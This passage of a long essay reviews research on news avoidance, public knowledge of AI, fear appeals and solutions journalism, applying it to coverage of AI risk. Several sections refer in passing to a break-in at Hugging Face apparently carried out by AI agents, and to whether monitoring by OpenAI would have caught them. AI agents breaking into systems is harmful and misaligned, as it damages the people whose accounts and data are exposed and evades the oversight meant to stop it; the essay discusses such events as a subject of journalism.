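If this is right, rewriting individual stories will do little to reduce news avoidance. Someone who has had too much news may not want a hopeful article about AI safety any more than a frightening one, since both are more news. Moe and Ytre-Arne instead recommend changes to delivery, such as severe limits on push notifications, an end to clickbait headlines, and sites that make it easy to take a break and worthwhile to return. In the 2025 survey, 79 percent of respondents had either never received news alerts or had already switched them off.

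Saturation could explain the 31 percent of avoiders who said the amount of news wore them out, but it explains the fall in interest less well. People who only needed a break should come back as interested as before, yet general interest has dropped by about 15 points and the casual group has grown by half. Nieman Lab (2023) reported that 35 percent of avoiders were interested in the latest twists of big stories that year, compared with 62 percent of people who never avoid the news. YouGov takes a new sample each year, so it cannot tell whether last year's avoiders returned to the news. Many avoiders are probably worn out by the amount of news, while others have lost interest.

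The institute explained the 2023 figures by saying that blow-by-blow reporting on a subject like Ukraine or national politics does well with regular readers but turns less interested people away. Daily updates on who has signed the latest AI warning could easily have the same effect, and the traffic figures would still look fine because most traffic comes from regular readers.

### What people mean by avoiding the news

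YouGov asks, "Do you find yourself actively trying to avoid news these days?", but a person who tries may not succeed. The Reuters Institute itself calls avoidance "as much an attitude as a behaviour", and in its own figures the two have not changed together. Since 2017, stated avoidance has risen by 12 points among both the youngest and oldest adults, while daily news use has fallen by 15 points among people aged 18 to 24 and by only 5 points among those aged 55 and over. In 2025, 64 percent of the young group followed the news daily, against 87 percent of the older one. Much of the young group's decline must therefore have some other cause. The institute explains that young people now come across news by chance while using social media for other things.

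People also disagree about what counts as news. The institute's interviews suggest that young people distinguish "the news", meaning politics, crime and business, from "news" in a broader sense. Someone who watches hours of YouTube videos about AI could honestly say they avoid the news.

Tracking software, which logs the sites and apps that volunteers open, gets around faulty memory and vague definitions. It could show whether the 42 percent read less than other people or read just as much and regret it. But it would miss television, headlines seen in a feed but not clicked, and conversations at work. The survey may also undercount consistent avoiders, because YouGov polls online and people with no interest in the news have little reason to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

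The institute cites research that links following the news to more political participation, better knowledge of current affairs and more resistance to misinformation. Someone who gives up the news altogether should lose some of each. The harm to selective avoiders is much less clear, because someone who skips the fourth update on a war and reads the fifth misses very little. The benefit of avoidance is equally uncertain. Thirty-nine percent of avoiders turned away because of their mood, but they were interviewed only once, so it is unknown whether they felt better afterwards.

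How much a person loses by avoiding AI news depends on which stories they miss. A software developer who skipped the Hugging Face break-in would have missed the advice to replace access tokens. A reader who skips the tenth interview with a scientist who fears human extinction from AI misses nothing they need to act on that day, though a voter might still want to know how many scientists share the fear.

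### Do stories about AI drive people away?

No published survey appears to have asked people whether they avoid news about AI, though pollsters have asked about other subjects. According to the International Federation of Journalists (IFJ, 2023), about four in ten of the people YouGov asked in 2023 said they avoided news about the war in Ukraine. It was the most avoided subject, followed by national politics and social justice. Americans were more likely to avoid national politics and social justice. A later American survey by the Media Insight Project found that about six in ten people try to avoid news about President Trump, Fox News reported. For the 2026 *Digital News Report*, YouGov asked whether the media were doing a good job on six long-running stories, none of them about AI: the cost of living, Ukraine, the Middle East, climate change, Trump's second presidency and immigration.

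In the United States, pollsters for AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) asked 1,036 adults between July 29 and August 10 how closely they follow information about 12 topics, which again did not include AI. The share who follow elections and politics extremely or very closely had fallen from 52 percent in 2024 to 41 percent, and the share for abortion from 41 to 24 percent. The 2024 poll took place during a presidential campaign, which probably accounts for much of these declines. The share for jobs and unemployment fell from 39 to 33 percent, only slightly more than chance would produce. Economic harm was among the most common subjects of alarming AI stories through 2024, but these figures give no sign that such stories had made Americans follow the job market more closely.

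The closest thing to a direct measure is a poll by Talker Research (2026), a commercial pollster, in which 54 percent of 2,000 American adults said they were getting tired of hearing about AI. Forty-six percent felt that AI was everywhere and nearly impossible to escape, and another 29 percent thought that social media or their work was mostly pushing it on them. Idaho Business Review's *Majority of Americans tired of hearing about AI despite widespread use* (2026) describes the respondents as tired of hearing about the technology's necessity and benefits, which sounds more like fatigue with advertising than with warnings. Someone who is sick of being told to use an AI assistant might enjoy a story about its dangers. People can also be tired of a subject and keep clicking on stories about it.

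News avoidance has risen 13 points, and 9 of those came by the 2022 survey, which came out months before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI a constant subject in the news. Stories about AI cannot have caused that part of the rise. Even after 2022, only a small minority of AI articles mentioned existential harms, and people complained far more often about coverage of war and politics. AI stories have at most added a little to news that many people already found overwhelming.

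People could start avoiding news about AI. The war in Ukraine, the subject people avoided most in 2023, was frightening and went on for a long time, and most readers could do nothing about it. Prolonged coverage of extinction risk from AI would have the same three features. Whether it would drive people away is a guess until a news avoidance survey includes AI in its list of topics, which would add only one line to the survey.

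### What people know about AI

The most recent large test of public knowledge about AI comes from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by Rutgers University researchers. Its report, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, covers an online survey of 5,154 American adults between July 5 and August 1, 2026. Fifty-nine percent said they understand the basics of how AI works, up from 50 percent in late 2024. The researchers then asked all respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48 percent.

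People who use AI every day were much more confident than other people but hardly any better informed. Eighty-two percent of them said they understand the basics, and their average test score was 49 percent. Daily users make up 27 percent of the population, so the published figures imply that only about half of everyone else said the same. The two groups therefore differ by around 30 points in confidence but by only one or two in test scores. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the report, concluded that use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge".

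Using a chatbot every day might make people more confident without teaching them how it works. They learn which requests work and get a fluent reply nearly every time, but they learn almost nothing about how the system produces that reply, just as years of driving teach very little about engines. News coverage has not filled the gap. The study of health stories in the previous section found that the stories rarely explained that a language model composes its answers instead of looking them up. Between the two surveys, the share of Americans who have used at least one major AI tool grew from 50 to 72 percent, so many more people have had the experience that could produce this confidence.

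Ognyanova is right to say "appears." The figures compare different people at one moment, so confident people may also take up AI sooner and use it more. Respondents decided for themselves what "the basics" were, and some may have thought only of how to write a good request. They were online volunteers from a market research company's panel, not a random sample. The researchers weighted the sample to match the population, including by internet use, but people who answer online surveys may still be more comfortable with technology than most people.

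The score of 48 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing which answers people could choose. If the only options were "accurate" and "inaccurate", Americans did no better than guessing, which would produce 50 percent on average. If people could also answer "don't know" and the researchers counted that as wrong, the same score could reflect a fair amount of real knowledge. The average also doesn't show whether everyone believed the same few myths or different people missed different things, which journalists would need to know before deciding what to explain.

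Understanding AI is different from understanding its risks. Experts disagree about the largest question, how likely AI is to cause human extinction, so a test of knowledge about risk couldn't mark answers to it right or wrong. Such a test could instead ask whether a human told the agents to attack Hugging Face, or whether OpenAI was monitoring them at the time. Someone who knows exactly how a language model works could get both wrong, and someone who followed the break-in closely could still believe that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

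People have feelings and opinions about AI regardless of how much they know about it. Half of the Rutgers respondents said AI worries them, and the share who said it makes them angry rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent. Fifty-nine percent wanted strict regulation because of the risks, while 25 percent preferred minimal regulation to encourage innovation. Among daily users, 48 percent were worried, almost the same as in the whole population, so familiarity with the tools does not seem to calm people much. This comparison does not show whether knowledge would calm them, because daily users know barely more than everyone else.

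## When does a frightening message lead people to act?

Half of the Americans in the Rutgers survey said AI worries them, but worried people often do nothing. Health researchers have studied why since the 1950s, mostly with *fear appeals*, messages that describe a serious danger and recommend a way to avoid it. A poster that shows a diseased lung and gives the number of a helpline for smokers is a fear appeal. In experiments, fear appeals usually shift people slightly toward the recommended action. They are more effective when they tell people that the action works, but nobody can yet say that with confidence about any remedy for the largest risks of AI.

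### Witte's model

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), partly to explain why some fear appeals fail. In the model, as she described it in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), people respond to a frightening message by making two judgments, one after the other.

People who see a frightening message first judge the threat's *severity*, or how bad the harm would be, and their own *susceptibility*, or how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message. In 1988 US officials urged 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a gas from the ground that can cause lung cancer. The test was simple and cheap, but hardly anyone reacted. People underestimated how serious radon was and believed their own homes had less of it than average.

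If the threat seems real, people then judge efficacy, which also has two parts. *Response efficacy* is the belief that the recommended action would prevent the harm, and *self-efficacy* is the belief that one can carry it out. A smoker may be certain that quitting prevents cancer but also certain that he could never quit.

People then weigh efficacy against threat. As long as efficacy is greater, they deal with the danger by changing their attitudes, plans or behavior, which Witte calls *danger control*. When the threat is greater, they deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying or playing down the danger, or deciding that they are being manipulated. Witte calls this *fear control*, and it begins at what the theory calls the *critical point*. Someone with moderate confidence in a remedy should therefore respond better as a message becomes more frightening, until the threat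 suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up. If a message contains nothing about efficacy, people rely on past experience and existing beliefs to judge it.

Some news avoidance looks like fear control. A reader who scrolls past every story about AI because the subject scares her is managing her fear, and a reader who dismisses the warnings as hype may be doing the same. But someone who has weighed the evidence and found it weak will also scroll past or say "hype", and a site's traffic figures don't distinguish between the two.

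Witte also expressed the balance between threat and efficacy as a score. Researchers ask people to rate the threat and the efficacy of the recommended response, put both ratings on a common scale and subtract threat from efficacy. A positive score predicts danger control and a negative one fear control. In a pilot study, 40 students read a message about preventing AIDS. Those with positive scores had more favorable attitudes to condoms, but the difference in their intention to use them could have been due to chance. Witte called these results preliminary. The method is also limited because the common scale measures each person against the group's average, so about half of any audience will score negative, whether the audience is calm or terrified.

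### What the experiments found on average

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues' *Appealing to Fear* (2015) pooled 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The experiments ran from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). Each compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder message, a neutral one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behavior together was d = 0.29, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. This means the typical person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the message had made no difference.

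Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. The averages were also 0.43 for messages that recommended a single action, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for those that recommended a repeated one, such as exercising. Messages that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behavior, while those that stressed both severity and susceptibility changed all three. This suggests that stories about human extinction may do little to change behavior, because they easily convey severity but rarely make readers feel that extinction is about to happen to them.

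In 21 samples that tested at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did no better than the middle one (d = −0.05). Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that extra fear stops helping beyond a certain point but does no harm. However, the margin of error runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so the data are also compatible with moderate harm or a moderate gain.

The team's best-known conclusion is that it found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. This holds for the average of every group of studies it compared. But about 85 percent of the variation between samples reflected real differences rather than chance, and the conditions the team examined explain only part of it. The pooled outcomes also did not include avoidance or denial, the reactions Witte's model predicts when people manage their fear instead of the danger. The analysis therefore shows that frightening messages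 rarely push attitudes the wrong way, but not whether people who have seen one will look at another.

### The dispute over efficacy

Critics of fear appeals argue that most of these experiments cannot test the theory. They say a proper test has to vary threat and efficacy separately and measure what people do, since people can state an intention without acting on it. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) found only six studies that met this standard. In those studies, threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy did so only when threat was high (d = 0.71).

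Kok, Peters and colleagues argued in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018) that scaring people changes their behavior only under "specific, rare circumstances". Their main example was smoking. According to Malouff's summary in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour* (2018), they argued that smokers have little confidence that they can quit, and that no convincing experiment shows that fear works on people with so little confidence. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published replies to their paper, including Malouff's. In another reply, Brewer, Hall and Noar defended picture warnings on cigarette packs, which they said increase quitting.

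Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as low efficacy. In the pooled data, messages without any efficacy statement still had a positive effect of 0.21. This doesn't necessarily refute the critics, because people who receive such a message may already feel able to act. Nearly everyone knows how to get a vaccination, for example. A message that tells people the recommended action is difficult is a harder test.

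*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. The average effect on intentions and behavior was 0.31. In the 10 comparisons where the message stressed that the action was difficult, with just 575 people, the effect was only 0.09 and could not be distinguished from zero. The result fits the critics' claim that fear does little for people who doubt themselves, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that fear harms them. By the end of the 2018 exchange, both sides accepted that fear alone has at best a small effect on people with low efficacy, but they still disagreed about whether it harms them.

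Bigsby and Albarracín also separated the two parts of efficacy, which earlier analyses had mostly combined. Messages that told people the action works had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages that did not mention whether it works. Telling people they could carry it out made no difference (0.29 with the assurance, 0.31 without), but this result is shaky because only one study in the collection had varied self-efficacy on its own. The analysis is also not independent confirmation of the 2015 one, because Albarracín worked on both and the later search added only 15 comparisons to those taken from the earlier collection.

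Newer research has not settled whether fear appeals change behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, 42 of them published from 2020 to 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

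### When the remedy is a law or a treaty

Four in five of the comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín pooled were about health. Health choices suit these experiments because the person who reads the message can act on it and is protected by doing so. People can't protect themselves from other people's AI systems in the same way. The few studies of environmental dangers, where one person's choice also achieves little, had an average effect of 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 for the environment and society, with a margin of error that extended nearly to zero. The 0.06 and 0.24 estimates are rough because they come from 11 and 13 samples, but they are the closest that the fear-appeal literature comes to AI policy.

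Someone deciding whether to press for a law on AI has to believe more things than someone deciding whether to use sunscreen. She has to believe that she can write to her representative, that enough other people will do the same, that the government will respond, and that the law would work. For a treaty, she also has to believe that rival countries would sign it and comply. Self-efficacy is the belief that she can write, and response efficacy is the belief that the law would work. Political action also depends on *collective efficacy*, the shared belief that a group can achieve something by acting together. A person may be confident that she can send an email and that compulsory testing would make AI safer, but still do nothing because she expects nobody else to write.

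Even strong collective efficacy may not be enough to make people act. A vaccine protects the person who gets it, but a law protects everyone, including people who did nothing to get it passed, so a reader who expects the campaign to succeed can leave the work to others. There is little evidence on how fear and collective efficacy combine. *Climate Catastrophe*, which reports one climate experiment, found that a message about efficacy raised people's intention to act together but not individually, and that a more frightening message did no better than a milder one.

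The distinction between danger control and fear control is also harder to apply when the remedy is political. Witte's example of fear control includes people who live beside a nuclear reactor and join angry protests. But if only a government can close the reactor, protesting may be the most practical way to deal with the danger. Researchers who applied her categories unchanged to AI might count a march for stricter laws as fear control rather than an attempt to reduce the danger.

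People who cannot remove a danger themselves still want to know what others are doing about it. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European authorities tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations. Only 11 percent of respondents wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened. Another 43 percent wanted to know about preventing accidents and the effects of radioactivity.

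A solution frame also gives information about efficacy, but it includes the solution's limitations. The efficacy statements in health experiments are usually simple assurances, such as that condoms prevent HIV infection. No message in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection combined encouraging and discouraging information about efficacy, so the research on efficacy statements is weak evidence about the effect of a story that reports both a safeguard's successes and its failures.

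### What the model predicts for the Hugging Face story

The table below scores the three openings about the Hugging Face break-in on the four parts of the model, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). The scores are the author's judgments of how an ordinary reader would respond, and nobody has tested the openings on real readers. The last column subtracts the total of the two threat scores from the total of the two efficacy scores, as Witte's worked examples do.

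| Opening | Severity | Susceptibility | Response efficacy | Self-efficacy | Efficacy minus threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −9 |
| Present-harm, reader with a Hugging Face account | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 | +3 |
| Present-harm, reader without an account | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Solution | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | +2 |

The model predicts that readers of the catastrophic opening who take the threat seriously and know of no remedy would respond with fear control, meaning they would avoid the subject, deny the danger or suspect manipulation. Readers who think the danger remote would ignore it, as most households ignored radon. Readers who already believe in a remedy, such as a pause in AI development, might act on that belief, since the opening offers no remedy of its own. The positive average in the meta-analyses does not contradict this prediction, because fear appeals recommend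 an action and the catastrophic opening, like many news stories about extinction, does not.

The present-harm opening should lead account holders to replace their access tokens, because the threat is personal and the remedy takes a few minutes. Other readers will probably ignore it. Their score is negative, but the subtraction is misleading here because the threat is too small to frighten them.

The score misleads in the other direction for the solution opening. It is positive because the opening gives evidence that monitoring would have helped, but an ordinary reader has little reason to feel threatened and no part in installing the software, so the model predicts little action from the public. A security manager at another AI laboratory would score high on all four parts and is the reader most likely to act.

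Under the model, a fourth opening would be the most likely to lead the public to act. It would explain how a similar break-in could reach the reader's own bank or hospital, report the evidence on monitoring, and tell the reader about a pending vote on making monitoring compulsory and how to influence it. Even then, the reader would have to believe that enough other people would join in.

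## Do solution-focused stories keep readers and win support?

Witte's model predicts that a story about a working safeguard will reassure more readers than it moves to act. Experiments on solution stories mostly support this. Readers are in a better mood afterward and often more convinced that something can be done about the problem. Results on whether they become more willing to help are mixed, and only one of the three experiments that measured what people did found an effect. There is only weak evidence that such stories win trust or support for new policies, or that they bring back people who avoid the news.

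*Scaling solutions journalism* (Herrera-Damas and Requejo-Alemán, 2026) reviewed 41 peer-reviewed studies from 2016 to 2025 and concluded that solution stories consistently improve readers' feelings and sense of efficacy but have uneven effects on behavior. The Constructive Institute's *Constructive Journalism Works* (2024) gives a finer breakdown, counting results by outcome for 18 peer-reviewed experiments that compared constructive and conventional stories among adults. A few studies appear in two columns because they tested more than one measure or topic.

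| Outcome | Studies with a positive effect | Studies with no effect | Studies with a negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-efficacy | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Perceived quality of the story | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Trust | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Knowledge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Intention to help with the problem | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Intention to follow the topic or outlet | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Sharing online, mostly intended | 2 | 6 | 0 |
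| Signing a petition or giving money | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The table has no rows for policy support or return visits because the institute did not count them. Its count gives small and large experiments equal weight, and a finding of "no effect" may only mean that the study was too small to detect one.

The institute promotes constructive journalism, and its figures on self-efficacy look more favorable than those of two researchers who study it. In *Reflecting on the state of constructive journalism research*, McIntyre and Lough examined 22 experiments published through 2020. Three found that the stories raised self-efficacy and four found that they did not. The only study in the institute's figures that found no effect on self-efficacy dates from 2021, so the institute must have excluded those four or classified them differently. McIntyre and Lough thought it "premature to make sweeping claims"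 about anything except emotion.

### Better mood, with or without a solution

Every experiment in McIntyre and Lough's review that tested emotion found an effect. The cause is less clear, because researchers have changed different things and called all of them constructive.

Baden, McIntyre and Homberg's 2019 paper, *The impact of constructive news on affective and behavioural responses*, reported two experiments that show the problem. In the first, 259 people, most of them university graduates, each read two hopeful news stories, about the environment and peace, and two bleak ones, about the environment and war. The researchers called the bleak stories "catastrophic", but they covered subjects such as dying coral reefs and the war in Syria, not human extinction. People felt better after the hopeful stories and said they were more motivated to give to charity, live more sustainably or make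 their opinions known. In written comments, 16 people said the hopeful stories had inspired or empowered them, while only one expressed an intention to act after the bleak ones.

But a story about peace differs from a story about war in far more than its frame. Participants also read both kinds, so they could guess what the researchers expected, as the researchers pointed out. Their second experiment avoided both problems by having each of 480 Americans read one version of an invented story about parking meters that collect money for charity. The facts were much the same in each version, but the people in the story expressed hope and pride, despair and anger, or no particular emotion. Readers of the hopeful version were more willing to sign a petition, donate or share the story than readers of the gloomy one. Neither group differed reliably from readers of the neutral version, however, so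 the experiment doesn't show that hopeful language is better than plain reporting, and it didn't test the effect of including a solution.

McIntyre (2019), in *Solutions Journalism*, had people read one of three stories about a social problem. One described an effective response, one described a response that did not work, and one described no response. People who read about the effective response felt less negative and liked the article more than either of the other groups, but they were no more likely to act or to say they would.

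Most safeguards against dangerous AI work only partly, or work in tests but may fail elsewhere. If readers feel better only when a response to a problem succeeds, an honest story about such a safeguard will probably lift their mood less than the stories in most of these experiments did.

### Why feeling better need not lead to action

The most encouraging early results came from a 2014 test that the Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas at Austin ran with the Solutions Journalism Network. The researchers took three articles from a *New York Times* series on solutions, about traumatized schoolchildren, homelessness, and poor people in India who lack clothing. They made a second version of each by cutting the part about the response to the problem. People who read the full versions scored higher on almost every measure, including interest in the subject and willingness to share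 the article, donate money and get involved.

Two features of the test inflated these results. The solution versions contained everything in the problem versions and more, so their readers may have felt better informed simply because they had read more. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the 1,500 participants for failing to say correctly whether their article had reported a solution. Readers of the solution versions were more likely to answer correctly, so the two groups left in the analysis were no longer comparable. When the researchers included nearly everyone, three main effects remained. Readers of the solution versions were more likely to think they had gained knowledge, to feel inspired or optimistic, and to believe that effective ways to deal with the problem exist.

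The Center for Media Engagement ran a better test for its 2016 report, with money from the Solutions Journalism Network. A sample of 834 American adults read one of two articles about the working poor. The articles had the same headline and photograph and were nearly the same length. One covered only hardship, and the other also covered organizations that were helping. The researchers published test statistics that convert into approximate differences in standard deviations, the same unit as the fear-appeal results:

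- feeling inspired or optimistic: 0.40
- believing that there are effective ways to address the problem: 0.30
- believing that one can contribute to a solution oneself: 0.15
- wanting to get involved: 0.09, which could be chance
- wanting to donate: 0.01, which is practically nothing

The effect of these stories gets smaller as the outcome gets closer to readers giving their own time or money. In Witte's terms, a story about an organization that helps the poor raises response efficacy, the belief that something works. It does less to raise self-efficacy, the belief that one can contribute, because it describes the work of trained staff, which the reader is not trained to do. Readers who believe they can contribute may still not do so because of cost, other priorities or the expectation that somebody else will step in, and a news article does little to change these.

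Improving readers' mood may even make them less likely to act. People who feel bad about a problem can relieve the feeling by helping, and a story that relieves it first removes that reason to help. Readers who learn that capable people are already working on the problem may also reasonably conclude that their own help is needed less than they had thought. But people who feel hopeless often do nothing, so improving their mood could make them more likely to act. These opposing effects could cancel out on average, which would explain why researchers often find almost no effect on action.

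Another reason could be a mismatch between the solution and the reader. Readers can recycle at home, for example, but only a government can pass a law. Schäfer, Gorski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solutions that Move Us*, a preregistered experiment with 730 people in Germany. The articles were about deforestation or electronic waste, and offered no solution, a solution for individuals or a political solution. Neither kind of solution significantly affected self-efficacy or what people intended to do. An additional analysis suggested that articles with a solution made people feel less bad.

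I give this result more weight than the Texas test of 2014 because the researchers kept to a plan and varied the kind of remedy, and because the political version resembles most stories about AI policy. But it covers only two subjects, both environmental. Maduneme and Segrè Cohen did find stronger intentions in a climate experiment, reported in *Solutions Journalism Stories Boost Pro-Environmental Behavioral Intentions*, and traced them partly to collective efficacy. A story may therefore need to show people acting together to make readers want to join them.

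Intentions are also easier to change than behavior. The Constructive Institute found just three experiments that measured whether people signed a petition or gave money. One found an effect and two, including McIntyre's, did not.

### Time on the page, trust and knowledge

Few researchers have watched real readers of a news site. The Texas center did so in two field tests with the *Deseret News*, a newspaper in Utah, whose site sent readers from its homepage to one of two versions of an article. In the first test, which used the articles about the working poor, readers of the solution version stayed about 30 seconds (25 percent) longer. In the second, about unemployed veterans, they stayed nearly 10 seconds (9 percent) longer. In both tests, though, the share of readers who left the site after seeing only that page was about 15 percentage points higher for the solution version.

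The researchers could not see where these readers went. Some may have left to look up the charities in the article, and others may have felt they had finished. Either would be a loss for a publisher that sells advertising by the page.

Both tests also had faults serious enough that an editor should not act on their results. In the first, 976 people reached the solution version and 563 the other, although the headlines and photographs were identical. An even random split would almost never produce such a gap, so the two groups probably differed in some unknown way. In the second, the newspaper illustrated the solution version with a neat man in uniform at a desk and the problem version with an unkempt man holding a "homeless vet" sign, so the pictures might explain any difference. Google Analytics, which recorded the visits, could normally time a page only when the reader went on to another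 page of the site. Because more solution readers left without doing so, their average time probably describes a smaller, more interested group. The experiment with 834 people gives better support for the time gain. Readers of the solution version there also spent about a quarter longer, though that result was barely statistically significant.

None of these tests measured whether readers came back the next day or month, which matters more to a newsroom than 30 seconds.

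Studies conflict on whether constructive stories increase trust. The Constructive Institute counts two experiments that found a positive effect and two that found a negative one. In one of the positive studies, *Mitigating the consequences of negative news* (2021), Christian Staal Bruun Overgaard reported that constructive stories raised both self-efficacy and credibility, and that people were more willing to "like" them but no more willing to share them. Both experiments with negative effects are German. In one, Roman Rusch and colleagues tested constructive television and suggested that audiences are so used to grim news that they suspect anything else. The institute infers that trust would rise if news as a whole became more constructive for long enough. This is possible, but an experiment done in a single sitting can't test it.

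Reading several constructive stories in one sitting does not seem to be enough to win support. Van Antwerpen, Fielding and colleagues, in *Testing Constructive Journalism’s Effects on Stigma, Trust, and Engagement*, gave 595 people three stories each about severe mental illness, in either a constructive or a traditional form. The constructive stories improved people's mood, reduced stigma towards mentally ill people and raised trust in health professionals. They did not change trust in the articles or in health news, or willingness to donate to a mental health charity. Readers were more inclined to "like" the constructive stories and to save the traditional ones, perhaps because they enjoyed the constructive stories and thought they might need the traditional ones.

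Readers' trust in the people a story describes can evidently change separately from their trust in the story. An article on AI monitoring could make readers more confident in the engineers who do it but not in the newspaper. Whether the added confidence is good depends on how trustworthy the engineers are.

Most studies find that solution-focused stories have no effect on knowledge. The Texas researchers asked people whether they felt informed, which is different from testing what they knew. Swijtink and colleagues tested recall and found that viewers remembered more facts from a negative report than from a constructive one, particularly when the subject was the housing market rather than a distant environmental threat. People may pay closer attention to bad news that affects them personally. If so, the present-harm frame would be better for teaching readers about something like voice-cloning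 scams.

### Does hope breed complacency?

The best evidence for the complacency objection comes from *The power and pitfalls of constructive journalism* (Livio, Tukachinsky Forster and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 1,011 people in Israel read an invented news story about Sunan, a Thai migrant worker who was injured at work, had no medical insurance because of his employer's neglect, and faced deportation. In one version he still trusted that justice would prevail, in another he had given up, and a third did not mention his feelings.

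Readers felt better after the hopeful version of the Sunan story than after the despairing one, as is usual with hopeful stories. On a seven-point scale, their negative feelings averaged 4.34 after the hopeful version and 4.64 after the despairing one, a difference of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Their positive feelings averaged 2.18 and 1.87, a difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Even after the hopeful version, readers' negative feelings were much stronger than their positive ones.

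Readers of the hopeful article rated it lower in quality than readers of the neutral version rated theirs (5.10 against 5.31), and they identified less with Sunan than readers of the despairing version did. According to the team's analysis, these reactions made readers hold the government less responsible for the problem and support policies to fix it less strongly, each by an estimated loss of about a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale. There was also a very small loss of knowledge, measured with questions about the story's subject. Good feelings raised readers' willingness to act, but feeling less anger and sadness lowered it.

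The loss of policy support is less certain than the change in mood. The researchers randomly assigned which version people read, but not how they reacted to it, so the link between people's reactions and their views on the policies is a correlation. People who were already unsympathetic to migrant workers may have both disliked the article and opposed the policies. The experiment also used one story in one country where migration is bitterly disputed.

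It also did not test a solution frame. Sunan felt hopeful, but the article showed nobody trying a remedy and gave no evidence about whether one would work. The corresponding AI story would be a profile of a safety researcher who is frightened by the technology but believes that people will sort it out. Newspapers publish many such profiles, which could make readers calmer without giving them any reason to be.

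A story that meets the Solutions Journalism Network's four criteria should be less likely to have this effect, because it has to describe the problem, name who is responding and report where the response fails, which tells readers what remains undone. This is reasonable but largely untested, since the experiments above did not compare solution stories that reported the response's limits with ones that left them out. Schäfer and colleagues, however, found no drop in intentions after any kind of solution. *Hopium or empowering hope* (2023), a meta-analysis of climate research, found that messages meant to inspire hope raised engagement very slightly on average (d = 0.08).

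The choice of solution could still affect whom readers blame. Livio and colleagues cite an experiment by Moore and colleagues (2021) in which readers of an inspiring story about people helping one another held individuals more responsible than readers of a story about the government's duties did. A series on how parents protect children from chatbots might meet all four criteria and still lead readers to see that protection as the responsibility of parents rather than of the companies that make the chatbots.

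### When a solution looks like an advertisement

The advocacy objection is that a reporter who spends weeks with a charity or company and then explains why its program works can easily become its publicist. *How Does the Audience Respond to Constructive Journalism?* (Meier, 2018) reports two experiments in which German readers and radio listeners received constructive or ordinary versions of news and features. They recognized the hope in the constructive versions and were more willing to share them. But Meier warned against using hope to decorate a difficult problem and advised journalists to keep their distance from positive examples. Otherwise, he wrote, people may suspect commercial or political influence.

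AI coverage is especially open to this suspicion because much of the evidence about safeguards comes from the companies that sell the models, such as OpenAI's estimate of how its monitoring would have performed at Hugging Face. A reporter who repeats that estimate is in effect advertising for the company, even if the estimate is right.

The criteria of evidence and limitations are the main defense, because they oblige the reporter to ask who produced the figures and where the response has failed, which a publicist would avoid. But if McIntyre's experiment is a guide, stories that report failure won't make readers feel better, since its readers did so only when the response worked. An outlet that adopts solution stories to cheer up its audience will therefore be tempted to drop the failures, and then the critics are right. If it wants to inform its audience, it has to accept that some of the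 stories will be discouraging.

Giving readers a more complete story may offset some of the negative effects of candid reporting. Nieman Lab's *People avoid consuming news that bums them out* (2019) describes a later Texas study in which Caroline Murray and Talia Stroud identified five elements of a solutions article. Articles with all five improved readers' mood, interest, knowledge, view of the article's quality and intention to read more on the subject. These results support detailed reporting more than cheerful reporting, and the researchers advised journalists to give readers as much information as possible.

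The criteria govern how a journalist covers a response, but not which response the journalist picks. If an outlet published ten rigorous articles about monitoring inside AI laboratories and none about licensing, liability or a pause in development, each article could meet every criterion and the series would still favor the remedy that the laboratories prefer. Entman's observation about the Gulf War, that a remedy missing from the coverage wins few supporters, applies here. Editors can guard against this by reviewing which responses they have covered over several months, including those that have gone badly.

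### What people say they want, and what they click

In the first experiment by Baden and colleagues, 47 percent of participants said they preferred positive news, 6 percent preferred negative news and the rest had no preference. But when asked which kind was more likely to catch their attention, 36 percent said negative and 26 percent said positive. People wrote about choosing good news and being unable to resist bad news, with one reporting "an uncontrollable impulse to find out more" about tragedies.

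When people choose stories in more realistic settings, their behavior partly matches their stated preference. In Andersen and Shehata's preregistered study, *Challenging the Spiral of Negativity* (2025), people chose repeatedly between positive and negative stories about Swedish schools, and they chose the positive ones more often. Those who already thought badly of the schools leaned towards the negative stories, so part of the apparent preference for bad news is a preference for stories that match existing views. Reading either kind made people's view of the schools more positive over time, perhaps because even the critical stories contained reassuring facts.

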